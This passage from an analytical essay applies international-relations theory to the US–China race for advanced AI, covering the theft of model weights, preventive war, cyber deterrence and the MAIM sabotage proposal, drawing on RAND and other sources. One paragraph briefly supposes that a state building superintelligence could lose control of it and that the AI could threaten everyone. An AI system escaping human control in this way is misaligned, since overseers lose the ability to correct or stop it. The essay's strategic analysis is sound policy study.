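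He also calls Waltz's theory too static. The number of great powers stays the same throughout a bipolar period, so it cannot explain why peace gives way to war at a particular time. He cites Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs as evidence, since each pair went to war when the two were essentially equal.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because third powers mattered in all of them. Persian money helped Sparta win, and Macedon allied with Carthage during the Second Punic War. A defender of Waltz can also point to the Soviet Union of the 1980s, whose leaders knew it was falling behind its only real rival, yet let go of Eastern Europe without a war. In Waltz's theory, a declining state can also build up its own strength instead of attacking.

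Copeland could reply that nuclear weapons had made attacking the United States suicidal. He thinks fear of decline led to crises instead, and that the state that expected to decline started each of the main crises of the early Cold War. The Cuban missile crisis seems to fit, since Khrushchev sent the missiles after Washington had announced that it knew how far ahead it was.

### The victim's chance and the thief's

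Neither Fearon nor Copeland discusses stolen AI models, so applying their arguments to theft is an inference.

A secret theft is over before the victim can act to prevent it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They had time to do so because the program took years and satellites could photograph the sites. President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev, who was not interested, and President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike about a month before the first Chinese test. If Chinese agents copied a model's weights, though, Washington would probably find out only after the balance had shifted, if it found out at all.

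A country whose AI was stolen could try to reverse the shift in power by destroying the computers running the copy. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the US nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. A spare copy on a hard drive would survive in any case.

In Fearon's model, a state's reason to attack comes from the losses it expects, not from those it has already suffered. After a theft, the United States would still have more chips and better methods, so it could expect to pull ahead again and would do well to wait. But American leaders might see the theft as the start of a long decline if they shared Amodei's view that, once the two countries were equal in AI, China's industrial strength would give it a lead in everything.

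China would be in the more awkward position because it would be level with the United States but expect to fall behind as its copy aged. It would also have only one rival to beat, so it would fit Copeland's description of a state with reason to attack. Suppose, as in the invented Taiwan dispute, that China has a 0.5 chance of winning while level and a 0.25 chance once the American lead returns to eight months. With *d* and *c* as before, the right side of Fearon's condition is 0.01, and the table gives the left side.

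| What China expects after the theft | Its chance of winning in the next period | Left side | Better choice for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American lead returns all at once | 0.25 | 0.175 | Attack |
| The lead returns in five equal steps | 0.45 | −0.005 | Wait |
| China steals again every 10 months and trails by two months on average | 0.4375 | 0.00625 | Wait, narrowly |

The third row treats the average gap as permanent and assumes that China's chance of winning changes in proportion to the gap.

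In the second row, China waits because the United States offers it 85% of the prize at the start. If Washington did not know about the theft, it would see no reason to offer so much, and China would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Secrecy can therefore restore the motive to attack even when the decline is slow. China also could not reassure the Americans by giving up its new strength, because it could return a stolen file and keep a copy.

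A second danger comes from surprise. Fearon compares two states with a large advantage in attacking first to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his simpler model, where the states divide a single prize worth 1, no peaceful division is safe if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.1, an increase of more than 0.2 is enough. Two states that run the same AI model might find many of the same software flaws, and the first to use one could get in before the other repaired it. Still, Fearon does not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. He thinks the advantage of striking first matters mostly because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

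Nuclear weapons weaken the thief's motive to strike first. In the example, if war cost China more than 4, or two-fifths of the prize's value, it would do better to wait however far its chances were going to fall. A nuclear war would cost it far more than that. Fearon gives another reason in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people, will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. A country that fell behind would still be nearly impossible to conquer, so it would have less to fear from its decline. This is less reassuring about Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. But Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders there too, because attackers have to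 cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

The hope of stealing again also gives China a reason to wait. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in the same collection that Beijing might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and relying on espionage to get the results, which it would expect to put to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then damage the source China was stealing from. If the Americans stopped the theft, China would lose this reason to wait and might think it had to act before its last stolen copy was out of date.

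So a state that caught up by theft would have a reason to act while it was level, but probably not a strong enough reason to start a war. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war. Such motives would matter more if a crisis over Taiwan had already begun for other reasons and Chinese leaders had to decide whether to back down and hope for a better moment.

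### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues against slowing AI down as a remedy for dangerous leaps in capability. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and what they will tolerate. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help diplomacy, because rival governments could use it to forecast each other's reactions to a blockade or sanctions.

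Her case depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results or the size of computing facilities. She admits that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy, and a state with a stolen model would hope for one. Even good visibility would only prevent miscalculation, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state attacks because it foresees its loss of power.

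A fast race also may not bring the uncertainty to a definite end. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment or where outsiders can see it. A theft could move the two states from the third phase to the fourth without the leader noticing.

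Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. The Cold War balance became fairly stable only after governments spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and building contacts between their armed forces. In AI, he writes, the situation could change completely within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might feel forced to strike first, even on poor information. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before any human can step in. He compares it to the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

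Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period very long unless governments hurried. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast, so governments may get Kreps's short period of uncertainty without the openness she thinks would make it safe.

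Brundage's view of security also counts against the case for theft. He thinks the United States and China might both be better off if each had well-protected AI, just as each would rather its rival's nuclear weapons were secure. Neither wants the strongest models to leak to terrorists or smaller states. If Chinese intelligence can steal from a laboratory, others probably can too.

### Two RAND models of the race

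Two RAND studies use game theory to ask whether the United States and China could escape such a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two states sabotage each other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds the possibility of a preemptive strike or of "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring.

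More surprisingly, the problem also gets worse when the two states play the game repeatedly. Repetition often helps players cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. It might not help here because, as with Fearon's gunslingers, a player killed by the first betrayal cannot punish anyone. A state that expected a wonder weapon to destroy it would be in the same position.

Root finds some room for cooperation when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other groups. These could give both states an interest in keeping the technology from spreading further. But mutual sabotage follows from his choice to start with a prisoner's dilemma, and it would not follow if each state expected to lose more from retaliation than it gained from sabotage.

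*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries without sabotage or war. Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B* for adopting the technology later. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, countries are more likely to hurry. If the risks are larger, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

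Theft could calm the race in this model because it would make coming second less bad. Suppose coming first is worth 10 (*A*), coming second is worth 4 (*B*), and hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Hurrying then gains the country 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so it hurries if the harm from the added risk is 1. If it could steal the winner's model, *B* might rise to 8. Hurrying would then gain it only 0.4, and it would not hurry.

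This is a better argument for theft than anything in Waltz, but it shows only that the state expecting to steal has less reason to hurry. The state expecting its AI model to be stolen may want to use its lead before it disappears. The argument also doesn't cover the weeks after the theft, when one government has the stolen model and the other may be about to find out.

### What leaders believe

Mueller thinks the actual pace of AI matters less for war than what leaders believe about it. He points out that the race leads to war only if some government acquires a motive to attack and then decides that attacking is a good idea. Its leaders will base both judgments on what they expect AGI to do. In Fearon's condition, *p*2 is a forecast, and a leader who wrongly thinks it will fall to 0.4 has the same reason to attack as one who is right.

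War games give some support for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act as political leaders and company executives. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes attack whoever is ahead. Players risk nothing real, so they are probably quicker to attack than presidents would be.

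In an earlier issue of Import AI, Clark discusses a RAND paper on preventive attack and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This makes it harder to know how to warn people, because telling officials what the technology might do would help them prepare for it but could also persuade them to strike. A theft would make this problem worse, because an intelligence agency reporting it would naturally stress how powerful the stolen model was.

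Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI so well that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. Protection is of limited use if an attacker would lose little by trying and failing. A government may also hesitate to retaliate for sabotage or a cyberattack when it cannot prove who was responsible. Sharing technology would have some of the same effects as theft, but because it would be done openly, the follower would have less to fear from the leader and both governments would know how they compared.

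A state can also make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets them first, instead of concentrating on winning the race or trying to slow it. In Fearon's terms, this would raise *p*2, the declining state's chance of winning later. A government that expects to be reasonably safe even after losing its lead has much less reason to fight to keep it. The same would be true of a state that had drawn level by theft and expected to fall behind again.

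## Mutual deterrence between two states with equal AI

Nuclear weapons made falling behind much less dangerous for the Cold War superpowers. In October 1962 the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Kennedy was considering an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor told him that a strike would destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, since even a few surviving missiles could have killed millions of Americans. If AI worked the same way, a theft that gave China the best American model might be enough to make each state afraid to attack the other.

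### Relative and absolute weapons

In his 1988 article, Waltz calls conventional weapons relative and nuclear weapons absolute. A country with 2,000 tanks is fairly safe if its neighbor has 1,500 but in trouble if its neighbor has 6,000. It also has to compare the quality of the tanks, the two strategies, how well each society and economy would withstand a war, and the skill of the leaders. It has to keep making these comparisons because the neighbor can always build more tanks.

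Waltz argues that a nuclear state needs only a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. He was puzzled that both superpowers kept building past that level, and thought the explanation must lie in their domestic affairs. He added that a state can stop comparing weapon counts only as long as no rival improves its forces enough to disarm it.

A weapon is absolute if a small number can do terrible damage and some would probably survive an attack, whether or not the two sides are equally armed. If AI were an absolute weapon, China could deter the United States from well behind, as long as it had enough AI to retaliate. If AI is a relative weapon, equality matters, but it lasts only until one side trains a better model. Either way, it is hard to see how matching the United States would create lasting deterrence.

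Whether two states with equal AI deter each other may depend on what they use the AI for. AI is already good at attacking computer networks. If it also became good at finding hidden submarines and missiles, it could undo existing nuclear deterrence.

### Cyber attack

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to American and Israeli agencies, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It spread through flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. Security researchers found the worm in June 2010, Microsoft repaired the flaws within months, and Iran replaced the machines. The value of such a cyberweapon depends heavily on what the defender knows, and it falls to almost nothing once the defender finds the flaw. If two states run the same model, each can search its own networks for the flaws that the other's copies would find. The state with more chips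 and staff will search faster.

A stolen model would pass the part of Waltz's test that concerns survival. A copy on a hard drive, with about 20 chips in an office building to run it, would survive almost any attack and might be harder to find than a submarine. But its owner could not be sure of doing much damage with it. Hackers would be attacking networks that the enemy is repairing, so a government cannot predict their results as it can predict what a warhead will do to a city. It also cannot demonstrate an attack in advance without revealing the flaw that the attack exploits.

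Waltz thought the mere possibility of retaliation was enough to deter because a nuclear attacker "risks losing all". His reasoning does not extend to cyber retaliation, which threatens much smaller losses. Suppose an attack would gain a state 10. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 to nuclear retaliation is an expected loss of 50, which should stop the attack, but a 50% chance of losing 10 through blackouts and frozen payments is an expected loss of only 5, which should not.

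If AI let attackers cut off a country's electricity for months, the losses would be much larger, and cyberattacks would start to look like an absolute weapon. Even then, nuclear weapons might still be the main deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has ever taken down the American power grid. China could make the same nuclear threat long before there were AI models to steal.

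Equal AI could still contribute modestly to peace. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects cyber intrusions to weaken confidence in complex military operations. When a radar fails, its operators may not know whether an enemy got in or the radar broke. If both sides have about equal cyber abilities, Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" because it makes starting an operation riskier. If only one side could remove every intrusion while disabling its rival's communications, it might gain a great deal, at least for a while.

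This is one of the better arguments for equality, but a secret theft would undermine it. Chinese commanders would know that their hackers had stolen the best American model, while American commanders would trust their own systems more than they should.

### Finding hidden submarines and missiles

The United States, Russia and China all hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's forces in one strike or build an almost perfect defense against them. Fearon doubts that AGI would make either possible.

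Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independent of what happens to the others. The table shows how the attack would probably turn out.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

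Planners would therefore have to know that they could destroy each launcher with near certainty, and Fearon thinks nobody could know this. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and no country can rehearse it against the real target. AGI might produce better simulations, but no one could check their assumptions, so a planner might not be able to tell a 95% chance of success from a 99% one.

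The threatened state could also make a first strike against its nuclear forces harder. Fearon suggests that it could build decoys, isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and send codes from printed tables. Commanders could choose routes by tossing coins, which no AI could predict without information it doesn't have. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, respectively. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that combining data from all the sensors needed to find hidden forces may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one.

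Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and a state can launch many of them alongside cheap decoys. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, states could smuggle small nuclear weapons into enemy cities in advance, as smugglers do with drugs. Russia has already responded to American missile defenses by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself.

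Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate this. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 it would have needed a great power to protect it. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Better AI could make a country much richer and its army much stronger without making it clear which side would accept more risk over Taiwan.

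*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by Pimpale, argues the opposite. It claims that AI could speed up research enough to make a counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, practical. The strike would only have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level the attacker can accept, which makes the problem easier than the table suggests. If the attacker destroys 95% of the launchers and its defenses stop 80% of the missiles that the surviving ones fire, an average of one missile gets through, and there is a 37% chance that none does.

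The table's assumption of independence may also make the defender look safer than it is, since a new way of detecting submarines might expose all of them at once. During the Cold War, the US Navy used microphones on the ocean floor to track many Soviet submarines for years without their crews knowing. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers a more speculative method, in which swarms of tiny drones jam the missiles' launch mechanisms, but he thinks it would probably leave dozens of warheads able to launch.

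Pimpale's argument depends on what a leader would accept, and Waltz thought leaders would accept very little. Waltz writes that once they are asking "Do we expect to lose one city or two?", they stop thinking about running risks. Fearon is probably right while the defender has time to respond, but he is less convincing if AI designs and builds new detectors faster than a navy can hide its submarines. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike, but he worries less about a planned attack than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will go first.

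Theft could help preserve deterrence. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. By most accounts, his information helped the Soviet navy realize how easily the Americans could follow its submarines, and it went on to build quieter ones. If China stole a model that was good at finding submarines, it could use the model to learn which of its own were exposed. That would make China's second strike more secure, which Waltz would consider good for peace. But China would not have the American navy's sonar recordings, and redesigning a submarine takes years.

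### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Others have tried to apply deterrence to AI development itself. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks summarized it in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on a forum for AI researchers. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

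The argument starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it might develop weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the AI itself might threaten everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, and they could not trust any promise it made about how it would behave afterwards. So they threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished, by secretly degrading the training run through a cyberattack, damaging the data center's power supply or, if those methods failed, bombing the data center. A state that expects this sabotage will not try to build superintelligence first.

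The trigger is a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest sign of such a bid would be AI systems doing AI research without people. They call this an intelligence recursion and think it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see MAIM as the default because states already have the motive and the means. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands prepare to disrupt it. The largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is lax. To make this situation safer, they recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, discuss red lines and eventually let inspectors in.

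Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and guesses how likely each is, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose its independence or its great-power status if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- It will respond with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down to avoid a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will happen as described. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each is more likely than not to hold.

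### The RAND critique and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Arithmetic shows when the objection holds. Suppose a program is worth *V* to the state running it, rivals will sabotage it with probability *s*, and sabotage inflicts a loss of *k* on the state beyond the loss of the program. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth (1 − *s*) × *V* − *s* × *k*. If *k* is 0, the state should always continue, unless sabotage is certain. If *V* is 10 and *s* is 0.8, the threat deters the state only if *k* is more than 2.5. If *s* is 0.5, *k* must be more than 10.

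A racing state would lose more by being sabotaged than by stopping voluntarily, because if it stopped it could keep its data centers and use them to serve customers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its program, which would leave less money for research. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a race. Minor sabotage would warn the racing state that worse was coming, and if it continued, its rivals would know what it intended.

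The RAND critics also argue that rivals would have to act on poor information about each other's progress, with no clear threshold for attacking. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Handrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond, and they think some vagueness about red lines can be useful. A race would be dangerous anyway, but a government that had publicly promised to attack if its rival crossed a line would find it harder to ignore a doubtful report of a crossing. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from MIRI, a research institute concerned about superintelligence, also finds that the current proposal does not meet the standard conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

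Several critics compare MAIM unfavorably with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition on which its name is modeled. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim would know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation". They argue that a state disrupts a project because it sees the project as a threat, whether or not it has been attacked, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

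That reply answers Wildeford's objection, but it also shows that MAIM cannot provide the mutual deterrence that the argument for theft depends on. In Waltz's account, nuclear rivals are safe because neither can gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires them to be ready to strike first. Mazarr makes this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance. The comparison with Iran is also weak, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

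### What is left to threaten after a theft

MAIM would be of little use against a model that China had already copied, because sabotage stops training runs and China would not need to train that model. The United States could still threaten the data centers that ran thousands of copies of it, or the training of China's next model.

China could make the same threat against the next American model. If the threat worked, the two states would stay level, because the United States could no longer use its better chips and methods to pull ahead. This is the only way MAIM might preserve the equality created by theft. Washington would have to let the state that had stolen from it end its lead for good, which seems unlikely.

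Having the same AI model would not make the United States and China equally vulnerable to each other's threats. If the United States had seven million advanced chips and China one million, and each could disable 500,000 of the other's, China could lose half of its computing power and the United States about 7%.

A better argument for theft is that it could remove the reason for sabotage. Delaney points out that if the trailing state can still steal weights late in the race, the leader may never get far enough ahead to threaten it, so the trailing state has no need to attack. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its independence or great-power status. If China's ability to keep stealing halved that estimate, the chance of the whole sequence would fall from 25% to about 13%. Similarly, Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with weak AI programs of its own, such as Russia, might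 prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

People who favor MAIM have a reason not to make American laboratories too secure. Hendrycks puts protection against terrorists ahead of protection against superpowers. Delaney, who takes no side, writes that one policy that would suit someone who preferred MAIM to an American race is to avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals could then see into American projects and disrupt them without bombs.

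But this would work only while China could keep stealing. If the Americans stopped the theft while they were automating AI research, China might fall behind very quickly and have a strong motive for a preventive attack.

### Protection instead of threats

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that rely more on withstanding an attack than on threatening one. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy includes a resilient AI industry and defenses against new weapons, and it draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would make falling behind less frightening and leave rivals with less to gain from an attack.

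Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress.
- The United States keeps investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- American society prepares for attacks and accidents involving AI.

Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. It would include spreading out and hiding AI infrastructure, protecting power and water systems, and practicing how to operate when computers fail. He also wants the United States to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. He accepts that the promises would not be enough by themselves, because the two countries trust each other so little.

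Mazarr expects mutual deterrence to work partly because he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that automates its own research could produce such a moment. They also fear that a heavily hardened and secretive AI project would look like a bid for dominance and cause panic. Mazarr thinks a hardened project would calm people because a rival could not destroy it in a first strike.

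Protection has limits in both RAND strategies. Defenses do little to discourage an attacker who would lose almost nothing by failing, as is often the case with cyberattacks. Mueller adds, in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state has to pay for most of its defenses in advance, and that a rival can look for whatever the state left unprotected. Good defenses might therefore reduce the damage from cyberattacks without making them much rarer.

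Neither plan needs the two countries to have equal AI. Frelinger and Mueller's would make sense for a state that was ahead, level or behind. Another RAND paper, published in July 2026, suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding the disruption AI causes. Mazarr's plan needs rough equality, because he wants each side to feel safe from falling far behind. But a state a few months behind might already be close enough if AI improves as gradually as he expects. If AI improves in leaps, a theft might help the follower more, but Mazarr's reasons for expecting calm would no longer hold.

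The superpowers also cooperated before their nuclear arsenals were equal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and others, argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other. When they signed it in 1968, the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.
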